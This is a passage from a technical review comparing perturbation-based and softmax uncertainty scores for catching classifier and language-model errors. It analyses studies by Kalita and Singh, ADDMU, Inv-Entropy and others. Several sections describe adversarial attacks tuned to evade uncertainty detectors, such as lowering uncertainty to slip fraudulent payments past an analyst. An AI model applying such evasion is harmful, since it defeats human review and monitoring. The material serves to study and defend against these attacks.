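| Frozen transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks (39) | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Last-layer ensembles (36) | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score did worse than softmax confidence in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score did better in only 6 of the 36 transformer runs and 3 of the 42 runs with fully trained networks.

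The consistency score also did worse than the last-layer ensembles in all 36 runs. This is weaker evidence about ensembles than it seems, because averaging the five output layers raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by only 0.003, so the consistency score was in effect being compared with ordinary softmax confidence again.

The score needs seven forward passes per image instead of one, and the measured slowdown was 7.9 to 15.2 times, depending on the network. Changing how the score measures shifts in confidence, or how much weight it gives them, did not close the gap. Applying the six image changes more strongly made the score worse; for the fully trained networks, its AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest.

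A score that performs worse on its own may still help when combined with others. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a logistic model based on softmax confidence and the margin, the AUROC rose by 0.001.

Their most direct test holds the margin roughly constant. In each of the 84 runs with frozen networks, they sorted the images into ten groups by margin and tested whether, within a group, the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for right ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. So for these changes and these networks, how far the logits moved gives almost no information about correctness once the margin is known.

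The redundancy condition concerns the whole displacement, so this test does not quite match it. Two displacements of the same length can have different effects, because one may raise the runner-up while the other raises every class equally. Label stability partly reflects direction, but it reached only 0.535 within the groups. The test also left out groups with fewer than five mistakes, which are mostly those with large margins, so it provides little evidence about confident mistakes.

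Kalita and Singh got a better result when they mirrored the images or shifted them by two pixels and used the mean confidence over these views as the score. This raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the fully trained networks. On the thirteen varied networks, it only equalled softmax confidence, at 0.865, but counting how often the views' labels agreed did much worse, at 0.742. That count discards the probabilities, whereas the mean uses them and cancels some of their noise.

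The gain from averaging suggests that the redundancy condition fails for those views, although Kalita and Singh consider the two consistent. The averaged confidence is a function of the clean logits and their displacements, so if the displacements carried no further information, it could not beat the best use of the clean logits. Softmax confidence may not be that best use, but the margin, which also uses only the clean logits, reached only 0.921 on the same networks. The other views of an image therefore probably contain some new evidence about its label, which is lost when disagreements are only counted. MC-AA's mutual information score also measures disagreement, so the entropy of its averaged prediction would be worth testing as an alternative.

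Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made an independent comparison in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, training two networks to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and testing them at three sites. For the abnormalities the networks reported, the decision margin detected false alarms better than agreement between an X-ray and its mirror image did in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, agreement did slightly better (0.616 compared with 0.607). They computed the margin from the average probability for the X-ray and its mirror image, so here too, averaging two views usually worked better than comparing them.

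### Whether the two studies conflict

Yan and Weng found that a perturbation score did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, while Kalita and Singh found that another did worse than softmax confidence on datasets including CIFAR-10. Both findings can be right because the studies changed the inputs in different ways. The explanation below is an inference that neither study tested.

A small FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin $m(x)$ by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$, so its effect depends on the margin's gradient with respect to the input, which the clean logits do not contain. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature changes the margin by a random amount whose standard deviation is only $\sigma\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_2$.

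The two payments discussed earlier both have margins of 1.5, but their radii are about 0.3 and 0.03. Suppose the margin's slope is the same for each of 100 features, 0.05 at the first payment and 0.5 at the second. An FGSM step of 0.1 then lowers the first margin by 0.5 and the second by 5, so only the second label flips. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves the margins by 0.05 and 0.5, so both labels nearly always stay the same. Counting label flips under noise would therefore rate the two payments as equally safe, although the second is ten times closer to the boundary.

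Images have far more features than these payments, so the contrast can be greater. In Yan and Weng's ResNet-18, the median estimated radius for correct predictions was about 0.0009. Kalita and Singh's noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, yet it flipped between 2% and 22% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, depending on the dataset. The networks differ, and Yan and Weng may have scaled their pixels differently, so the comparison is rough.

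The displacement test counts against the inference. Even if noise doesn't flip the labels, the size of the displacement should still reveal the slope. In the example, a single draw of noise for each payment would move the second margin further than the first about 94% of the time. If mistakes had much steeper slopes than correct predictions with the same margin, the test would probably have scored above 0.515.

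But that test averaged the displacements over six changes, and only the noise was random. The others, such as raising the brightness, move an image in one particular direction, which may be nearly unrelated to its steepest one. The length of the displacement also includes changes in logits that don't affect the label. And if the slope matters mainly for confident mistakes, as Yan and Weng's results suggest, the test left out most of the images where it would matter.

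The difference may also come from how the networks were trained. Yan and Weng fully trained their networks on the dataset in question, while the displacement test used only frozen networks. The consistency score came closest to softmax confidence on fully trained networks.

A single experiment could decide between these explanations. Researchers would test ordinary networks, both frozen and fully trained, without RAT or mixup. For each test image, they would record the clean logits, the input slope, the radius from a strong attack, the MC-AA score and the displacements under the six mild changes. They would then group the images by margin, with enough images to include confident mistakes, and measure how well each quantity separates right from wrong predictions within a group. They would also fit a model to the full clean logits and check on held-out images whether adding each quantity improves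 it.

If the radius and the slope separate correct from incorrect predictions within the groups but the mild changes don't, the worst-case direction adds information that average changes miss. If none of them does, the radius's lead on CIFAR-10 probably came from a weak softmax baseline or from the training. The experiment should include ImageNet, where the radius did worse in one comparison. The experiment needs no new training method, and the slope takes only one backward pass per image.

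## Corrupted, attacked and unfamiliar inputs

Kalita and Singh found that, on ordinary photographs, mild changes to the input added almost no information beyond softmax confidence. Their redundancy condition can fail, however, when something has distorted the clean output. Suppose a network gives two photographs the same logits and labels both "dog". The first does show a dog, but the second shows a cat, and noise from a poor camera has raised its logit for "dog". Softmax confidence is the same for both. A slight blur removes some of the noise, so the second label may change to "cat" while the first stays the same. A perturbation score can detect that difference.

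### Noise, blur and other corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a public set of damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, with 19 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Kalita and Singh ran 14 fully trained networks on it. Across all corruptions, the consistency score detected mistakes slightly less well than softmax confidence (AUROC 0.828 versus 0.835). It beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but did worse by about 0.04 on blurred images and was level or worse on weather effects and digital damage.

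The benefit was largest where the networks were most overconfident. On noisy images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring was the most useful of the six changes on these images, as the cat example suggests. A score that used only the blurred copy reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Kalita and Singh singled out blur after seeing the results, so the 0.878 may be slightly too high.

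They also compared models that used both confidence and the consistency measures with models that used confidence alone. The table shows how much adding the consistency measures raised the AUROC on noisy images, for each set of labelled images they used to fit the models.

| Images used to fit the model | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
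| Only corruptions that are not noise | 0.002 |
| Only clean images | 0.009 |

The gain almost vanishes unless the model was trained on some kind of noise. When Kalita and Singh held out blur instead, adding the consistency measures lowered the AUROC by 0.046. They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled, which is slightly too strong, because the plain consistency score needs no fitting and still beat the margin on noise. The rule for how much weight to give that score doesn't transfer to unseen shifts. A user with no labels could still switch to the consistency score if they knew that a camera was noisy, but they can't tell which score to trust without knowing what has changed.

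Softmax confidence detects changes in the data better than the consistency score does. When Kalita and Singh set an alarm threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others, softmax confidence reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 and the consistency score reached 0.72, where chance is 0.5. Their no-flip certificate stayed valid on corrupted images but became nearly useless, because it certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of them.

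Yan and Weng report a more favourable result for the robust radius. They tuned every score on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 15 of the corruptions. The radius detected mistakes better than the other scores under all 15, including blur. But they present these results only as plots and don't state whether they had trained the network with RAT, their special training method. RAT also improved plain softmax confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images, so if only the radius benefited from it here, the training could explain much of the lead.

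### Attacked images

An attack deliberately distorts the clean output. Kalita and Singh predicted that their score would beat softmax confidence on attacked images, then tested this on the same 14 networks with the multi-step PGD attack. A budget of 2/255 lets the attack change each pixel by at most 2 of the 255 steps between black and white. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random clean image gets a safer score than a random attacked one.

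| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from the training classes | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The fourth row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the image's features (the values in the network's second-to-last layer) with those of each training class. The last row measures how far those features move under the six mild changes.

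The consistency score beat softmax confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. At a budget of 2/255, it was also better at detecting mistakes in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32. Measuring the movement of the internal features worked even better, so using only labels and confidences evidently loses information.

An AUROC of 0.023 for softmax confidence means that the attacked image nearly always has the *higher* confidence. Treating high confidence as suspicious would give an AUROC of 0.977 at the largest budget and 0.895 at 4/255, better than the consistency score both times. That rule wouldn't be sensible in general, because it would flag the most reliable ordinary predictions and would fail against an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, since such an attack leaves confidence low. But the reversed scores do show that part of the gap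 between softmax confidence and the consistency score comes from the choice of a strong attack.

Larger models have the same weakness. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. It reports that an attack budget of just 1/255 lowered both accuracy and output entropy on most of them, so the model was wrong more often and appeared more certain.

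### Inputs pushed well past the boundary

The consistency score worsened from 0.829 to 0.726 as the attack got stronger. The linear fraud classifier shows why. Suppose a fraudulent payment has a margin of −0.5, where a positive margin means "legitimate", so the classifier correctly labels it fraudulent. Moving all 100 features by $t$ in the directions that favour "legitimate" raises the margin by $5t$. The table shows the effect if a thief can make such changes, with the MC-AA scores from the earlier five-copy example.

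| Change to each feature | New margin | L-infinity radius | MC-AA score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| just over 0.1 | just over 0 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

A fraudulent payment altered just enough to be classified as honest gets a high uncertainty score. If it is altered further, it gets the same score as an honest payment at the same distance from the boundary, and eventually a lower score than most honest payments.

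An attacked input's true radius can't exceed the attack's budget, because the original input lies within that budget and has a different label. But this limit is loose. A budget of 2/255 is about 0.008, while the median estimated radius for correct predictions in Yan and Weng's ResNet-18 was 0.0009. If the two studies scaled their pixels in the same way, an attacked image could lie almost nine times as far from the boundary as a typical clean one.

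In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in text classification. The usual attacks replace words or characters only until the label changes, so the classifier tends to give the top two classes nearly equal probabilities. Yin and colleagues found that existing detectors mostly caught attacked texts of this kind. They built a harder test from "far-boundary" examples, attacked texts on which the classifier is about as confident as it is on ordinary ones.

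"Far" here refers to the gap between probabilities, which is not the same as the distance to the boundary in the input. A classifier can be 90% confident about an attacked review and still change its label if one altered word disappears. ADDMU takes advantage of this by combining two measures:

1. For variation in the input, it blanks out random words in up to 100 copies of the text and averages one minus the probability of the originally predicted class.
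2. For variation in the model, it runs the unchanged text ten times with dropout switched on and takes the variance of the class probabilities.

It then converts each measure into the share of clean reference texts that score at least as high, and multiplies the two shares. Suppose 5% of clean texts have as much input uncertainty as a given text and 4% have as much model uncertainty. The product $q$ is 0.002. If the two measures were independent, the probability of a product this small on clean text would be

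$$q\,(1 - \ln q) = 0.002 \times (1 + 6.21) \approx 0.014$$

so the text is more suspicious than either measure alone would suggest. The two measures are unlikely to be independent, but this affects only the stated probability. The ranking depends on the product alone.

The next table shows the percentage of attacked film reviews that each method detected when it wrongly flagged 10% of clean reviews. The classifier was BERT, a widely used language model.

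| Attack | Softmax, usual | Softmax, far-boundary | ADDMU, usual | ADDMU, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 64.0 | 31.2 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| BAE | 45.1 | 12.8 | 45.9 | 51.4 |
| Pruthi | 53.2 | 31.1 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| TextBugger | 72.3 | 34.8 | 73.3 | 50.5 |

ADDMU is barely better than softmax confidence at detecting the usual attacks, but much better at detecting far-boundary ones. Far-boundary attacks still reduce its detection rate, despite the paper's claim that it is immune to them. When the classifier's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the share of TextFooler attacks ADDMU detected fell from 68.9% for the usual version to 53.6% for the far-boundary version.

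Yin and colleagues also claim, misleadingly, that two earlier detectors did worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare the detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of attacks caught, to the 50 that a detector would get by flagging half of all texts at random. But the test allows false alarms on only 10% of clean texts. Under that limit, a random detector would catch 10% of the attacks and have an F1 of about 17. On film reviews attacked with TextFooler, one of the two earlier detectors caught 31.9% of the attacks, with an F1 of 45.0 and an AUROC of 0.815.

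The ablation compares input variation and weight variation directly, using the usual TextFooler attack.

| Score (AUROC) | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.836 |
| Dropout variance | 0.945 | 0.891 |
| Word masking | 0.983 | 0.856 |
| ADDMU, both combined | 0.986 | 0.897 |

Masking did better than dropout on news but worse on sentence pairs. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because blanking out random words often destroys the relation between the two sentences. Combining the methods worked best on both tasks, but only slightly better than the stronger of the two. Yin and colleagues tuned ADDMU on attacked validation texts, which probably helped it against the same attacks in the test.

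Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed had changed the sentiment of the text, so the classifier's new prediction wasn't really a mistake. For example, the BAE attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes the review negative. When human readers relabelled the BAE film reviews, they reversed the sentiment label on 60% of those ADDMU missed and 14% of those it caught.

### Bayesian uncertainty on attacked inputs

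Early results for weight-based uncertainty were promising. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) used FGSM to attack four Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits, including one with MC dropout. They computed the gradient from the average prediction over several draws of the weights. Accuracy dropped quickly, but all three uncertainty measures rose: the entropy of the average prediction, the mutual information score and the share of draws that disagreed with the most common label. Random noise had a similar effect but required a much larger change to the image. Rawat and colleagues concluded that such networks could help detect attacks.

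A year later, Smith and Gal agreed that mutual information seemed to work for detecting attacked images, but they also found ways in which MC dropout fails and proposed improving it with ensembles of probabilistic models. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) found a more serious problem in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. On all five of their two-class tasks, they were able to alter emails or images so that a Gaussian process classifier mislabeled them with high confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the originals. Many of these inputs also fooled a Bayesian neural network, often with low uncertainty. Under a standard attack that ignores uncertainty, the Bayesian network's uncertainty was still generally higher for the inputs it got wrong.

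Whether the results are hopeful or discouraging thus seems to depend largely on whether the attack was designed to account for uncertainty. Most attacks in the newer positive studies were not. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that MC dropout uncertainty rose sharply when FGSM and two stronger attacks altered photographs of faces, but stayed stable on clean ones.

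*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty as the variance of the outputs over 100 dropout passes. For one image from a simulated set of landmines and other munitions, the variance was 0.222 before any attack, between 0.278 and 0.555 after FGSM attacks of increasing size, and 2.454 and 5.614 after two PGD attacks. All the attacks changed the predicted label.

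These numbers support dropout less strongly than they appear to. A noisy training image that the network apparently labelled correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the FGSM attacks would flag it too. The PGD values are also too large to be variances of probabilities, which can't exceed 0.25, so Lekhak and colleagues presumably measured the variance of the logits. Their network has a single dropout layer, just before the final one. Doubling every feature that enters the final layer would roughly double the logits and quadruple their variance, even though softmax confidence would rise. PGD tends to produce large logits for the wrong class, so the high variance may partly reflect the size of the logits rather than disagreement about the label.

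### Attacks on the uncertainty score itself

An attacker who can change an input to alter its predicted label may also be able to alter the uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested this on a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference to handwritten digits. On clean images, the entropy of the network's predictions separated digits from letters well. Attacks aimed at the entropy removed most of that separation. It was easier to make the network uncertain about digits than certain about letters, but a large enough change also made it certain about letters.

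If a bank's analyst reviews the payments that a classifier is uncertain about, a thief could get fraudulent payments past the analyst by altering them to lower the classifier's uncertainty. The thief could also raise the uncertainty on thousands of honest payments, which would overwhelm the analyst with false alarms.

Input-based scores are also vulnerable to attack. On four of their networks, Kalita and Singh tested an attacker who tries to keep the consistency score high. At a budget of 4/255, an attack that ignored the score changed 98% of labels, and the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attacker put heavy weight on keeping the score high, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks still changed the label. The 0.09 therefore comes mostly from images that the network still labelled correctly.

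The result with a moderate weight on stability is more worrying, because the attacker still changed 70% of labels while the AUROC fell to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that their score would withstand a better one.

An uncertainty score that works against attackers who ignore it may not work against attackers who know it. The score can still catch accidental errors, because noise and rare inputs don't adapt to it. To stop thieves, a bank also needs checks that don't depend on the classifier, such as spending limits or a call to the cardholder.

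Another option is to monitor groups of inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of recent images with a reference set of clean ones. They measure how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch and how those features vary when random noise is added to each image. To set a threshold with a fixed rate of false alarms, they repeatedly shuffle the images between the two sets and record the differences that arise by chance. At a budget of 4/255, a batch of ten images was enough to detect an attack almost every time, and Zhou and colleagues report that the method also worked against an attack designed to evade it. The test can't identify which images in a batch were altered, and a harmless change in the data, such as a new camera, can also trigger it.

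### Unfamiliar images

Kalita and Singh tested their 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images from outside the ten classes, using photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the consistency score did, with an AUROC of 0.890 against 0.841 on house numbers and 0.853 against 0.844 on CIFAR-100. They had predicted the CIFAR-100 result, and also that on house numbers the consistency score would not beat the Mahalanobis distance, which reached 0.889.

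Unexpectedly, a consistency score based only on faint noise reached 0.910 on house numbers, beating softmax confidence in 39 of 42 runs. It is hard to build a method on this result because the same score did slightly worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 (0.846) and was almost useless against strong attacks. A user would have to know what kind of strange input to expect before choosing which changes to apply.

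Weight-based methods have more reason to work on unfamiliar inputs, since networks that agree on the training data can still disagree elsewhere. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) found that, for Bayesian networks fitted by a common form of variational inference, disagreement in the highest logit detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. For example, suppose one draw of the weights gives the logits 10 and 0, and another gives 30 and 0. Both draws give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the mutual information is close to zero. But the highest logits differ by 20, which is a sign that the data did not determine the weights well for this input.

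### Stable mistakes on retinal scans

A perturbation score can also fail on data that nobody has corrupted or attacked. On retinal scans with four classes, Kalita and Singh's frozen ResNet-18 was right only 62.9% of the time, yet it gave 91% of the mildly altered copies the same label as the originals. One of the six changes, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged, which slightly raises the 91% figure. Across the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score detected mistakes on these scans with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.778 for softmax confidence.

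A network trained from scratch on the scans had the same problem, so features learned from ordinary photographs do not fully explain it. The network's accuracy was 75.3%, and 95% of the altered copies kept their label.

Part of the cause was a mismatch between the training and test data. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and 47% were normal, whereas each class made up a quarter of the test set. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but gave 82% of their altered copies the same label as the originals.

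Correcting the logits helped more than any perturbation could. To each class's logit, Kalita and Singh added the logarithm of the class's share in the test data minus the logarithm of its share in the training data. This raises the logit for drusen by $\ln(0.25/0.08) \approx 1.14$ and lowers the one for normal scans by about 0.64. The share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the networks they trained on the scans. The correction requires the class shares in the new data, and estimating them without labels gave a smaller improvement. If a bank's training data contain very few account takeovers, its classifier could make the same kind of stable mistake, labelling takeovers legitimate before and after every small change to the input.

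## Changing the prompt of a language or vision-language model

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot, "How long do I have to dispute a card payment?" The replies "120 days" and "You have 120 days from the purchase" give the same answer, while "60 days" gives a different one. Because each answer can be worded in many ways, there is no single boundary between the two highest-scoring answers. To tell whether the answer has changed, the bank first has to decide which texts mean the same thing. Researchers usually do this with a second model that predicts whether one sentence implies another.

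Text also can't be changed in small numerical steps. FGSM could shift the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the result would rarely correspond to a real word. Methods for text therefore swap words or rewrite the whole question, and they have to keep its meaning. "How long do I have to dispute a cash withdrawal?" differs from the customer's question by only two words but may well have a different correct answer.

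### Why the unchanged prompt needs repeating

Language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Semantic entropy, a widely used uncertainty score, relies on this randomness. The user asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers are 120 days and three are 60, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. Semantic entropy summarises the model's output probabilities, much as softmax entropy does for a classifier, so it is the natural baseline for any method that changes the prompt.

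Suppose the bank instead asks ten paraphrases of the question once each, and again gets 120 days seven times and 60 days three times. The model might give 120 days with a probability of 0.7 whatever the wording, or it might always give 120 days for seven of the wordings and 60 days for the other three. The mutual information between wording and answer is zero in the first case and 0.61 nats in the second, but the bank can't distinguish the two cases from one answer per paraphrase.

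Repeating an unchanged question can produce different answers if the model samples its output, but deterministic decoding gives the same answer each time. A study that credits a benefit to changing the prompt therefore has to compare the results with the same number of sampled answers to the original prompt. Otherwise, the benefit may come from asking more often. This comparison corresponds to testing whether perturbing a classifier's input adds anything to its softmax confidence.

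### Changes that should not matter

Most methods for language models use changes that keep the meaning, and not changes chosen to alter the answer. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, justify this with a simplified model. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct answer, expressed as a number, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the model's answer. Move $x$ at random, with standard deviation $\sigma$, but only in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged. For small $\sigma$, the variance of the model's answers satisfies

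$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat{f}(x')]}{\sigma^2} \approx \|\nabla \hat{f}(x)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat{f}$ and $f^*$. For example, suppose the correct answer is $x_1$ and the model computes $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. The second feature shouldn't matter, so we change only that one, and the model's answers vary by $0.25\,\sigma^2$. A model that ignored $x_2$ would show no variation.

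An FGSM step follows the model's steepest direction, whether or not that direction should affect the answer. If a prompt change truly keeps the meaning, two different answers can't both be right, so disagreement is direct evidence that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. For example, a model that computes $x_1 + 3$ gives the same answer when $x_2$ changes, even if that answer is wrong for every input.

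An attack on text, such as those Yin and colleagues used to test ADDMU, shows that some rewording changes the model's answer. Testing a random set of paraphrases measures how often rewording changes it.

### Inv-Entropy step by step

Inv-Entropy works as follows:

1. Collect several versions of the question. In the main experiments, ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases, which makes ten versions with the original.
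2. Ask the model every version several times.
3. Measure the similarity $a(x_i, x_j)$ of each pair of questions with a language model, and divide each row of the resulting table by its sum. This gives a matrix $P_x$ of probabilities for stepping from one version to another, with similar questions more likely.
4. Draw one answer per version at random and build the matrix $P_y$ from the similarities of the answers in the same way.
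5. Compute the score

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \sum_k P_y[i,k]\,P_x[k,i]$$

6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new draws and average the scores.

The term $q_i$ is the probability of returning to version $i$ after one step to a version with a similar answer and one step to a version with a similar question. Song and colleagues call the approach "inverse" because it works backward from an answer to the questions that could have led to it.

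To see what affects the score, suppose there are ten versions of the question and any two different versions are equally similar. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

| Similarity between questions | All answers agree | Two groups of five | All answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.42 | 3.10 |

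The score rises with disagreement among the answers only if the paraphrases differ from one another. If the similarity measure treats all the paraphrases as identical, the score is always $\ln 10$, whatever the model answers. The score also depends on how varied the paraphrases are, as well as on how much the answers disagree. Ten contradictory answers to close paraphrases score 2.43, about the same as answers that fall into two groups when the paraphrases are looser.

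Song and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that similar questions received different answers, or that different questions received similar ones. The formula doesn't behave that way in a simple test. Suppose there are eight versions of a question in two groups of four, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.5 between them. If each group gets its own answer, the score is 2.39. If both groups split evenly between the two answers, the score is 2.08, the same as when all eight agree. In this example, the score rises when the answers follow the wording, but not when the same wording gets contradictory answers. This could be useful, because contradictory answers to the same wording may only reflect random sampling, but users should know about it.

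### Searching for more varied questions

Because the score depends on variety, Song and colleagues also developed GAAP, a genetic algorithm that searches for more varied versions of the question. It starts with copies of the question, each with one keyword deleted or replaced by a synonym, a broader term or a narrower one. In each round it selects some versions, favouring those closest to the original, then recombines segments from different versions and makes further substitutions. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or once every version's similarity to the original falls below 0.7. The final set mixes versions from early and late rounds.

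GAAP stands for "genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation", but the search as the authors describe it selects versions by their similarity to the original question and doesn't look for a changed answer, so it isn't adversarial in the sense that FGSM is. It doesn't reliably preserve meaning, since replacing "card payment" with "payment" could change the correct answer. The authors accept that some versions drift in meaning, and use the similarities to give those less weight. GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on the three datasets they compared, with both language models they tested. This fits the table above, although some of the extra disagreement may be legitimate where the change to the question also changed the correct answer.

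### Results against repeated sampling

The next table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, using paraphrases written by ChatGPT. DegMat and LUQ are two other scores that measure how well repeated answers to the unchanged question agree. The first three datasets contain factual questions, MMLU multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K school mathematics problems.

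| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
| DegMat | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Inv-Entropy, one answer per version | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Inv-Entropy, several answers per version | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |

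The full method comes first on every dataset. The stated margins are around 0.05, however, so only its lead on MMLU is clear.

When the model answers each version of the question only once, Inv-Entropy loses most of its lead. It is about level with the best rival on TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K, slightly behind on Natural Questions and clearly behind on MMLU. Song and colleagues describe this as a small loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer queries, but on MMLU the AUROC falls by 0.176. Much of the method's advantage seems to come from asking each version several times. Their main comparison doesn't use the same total number of answers for the unchanged question, so it can't show how much the paraphrases contribute.

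One baseline, kernel language entropy, also looks wrong. It measures the spread of answers by their similarity, and its AUROC is between 0.333 and 0.360 on all five datasets. A score that is consistently that far below chance probably has its sign reversed, and reversing it would give 0.64 to 0.67. The paper's other test counted how often each score rose with the temperature. Kernel language entropy seldom did, which also suggests a reversed sign.

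### Paraphrases in conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases for a different purpose, in conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. For a multiple-choice question, each option's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. If the target is 90%, the user scores the correct options of calibration questions with known answers and sets the threshold at roughly the value that 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

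A paraphrase can change the probabilities and therefore the set. Xin and colleagues make the set more stable by combining each option's scores over several paraphrases. If the scores for one option are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean version uses 0.4 and the worst-case version uses 0.7. A weighted version gives more influence to paraphrases closer to the input. Inv-Entropy uses the variation between wordings to estimate uncertainty, whereas the mean version averages it out. Kalita and Singh had a similar choice with classifiers' predictions on mirrored and shifted images, and averaging the predictions worked better than counting disagreements.

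The 90% guarantee holds if the calibration questions and the new questions come from the same source and are processed in the same way. If only the new questions have already been reworded, the guarantee holds only if paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing tools may move a little further from the original with each rewrite, but Xin and colleagues found that coverage generally stayed near the target in this case too.

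Their sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the language model's raw probabilities. But most of the reduction came from a small extra network that they trained on labelled questions to predict the answer from the language model's internal features. The paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable under rewording.

### Small noise on images

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and an image can change by a small numerical step. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, make use of this and leave the question alone. Their method, VSE, makes ten copies of the image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each and asks the question once per copy. It groups the answers by meaning and picks the most central answer in each group as its prototype. The score is

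$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ is its prototype and $d$ measures the difference in meaning. With groups of seven and three answers and a distance of 0.8, the score is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$. Different wordings of one answer don't raise it, because they fall into the same group.

Ta and colleagues keep the question fixed because paraphrases can outweigh the effect of the image. They combined several paraphrases with several noisy images, grouped the answers and checked whether those in each group tended to share a paraphrase or an image. With Qwen2.5-VL, the most common paraphrase in a group accounted for 54% of its answers on average, and the most common image for 39%. The gap was smaller with Gemma 3, at 37% and 35%. If they used as many paraphrases as images, the answers depended more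 on the wording than on the noise.

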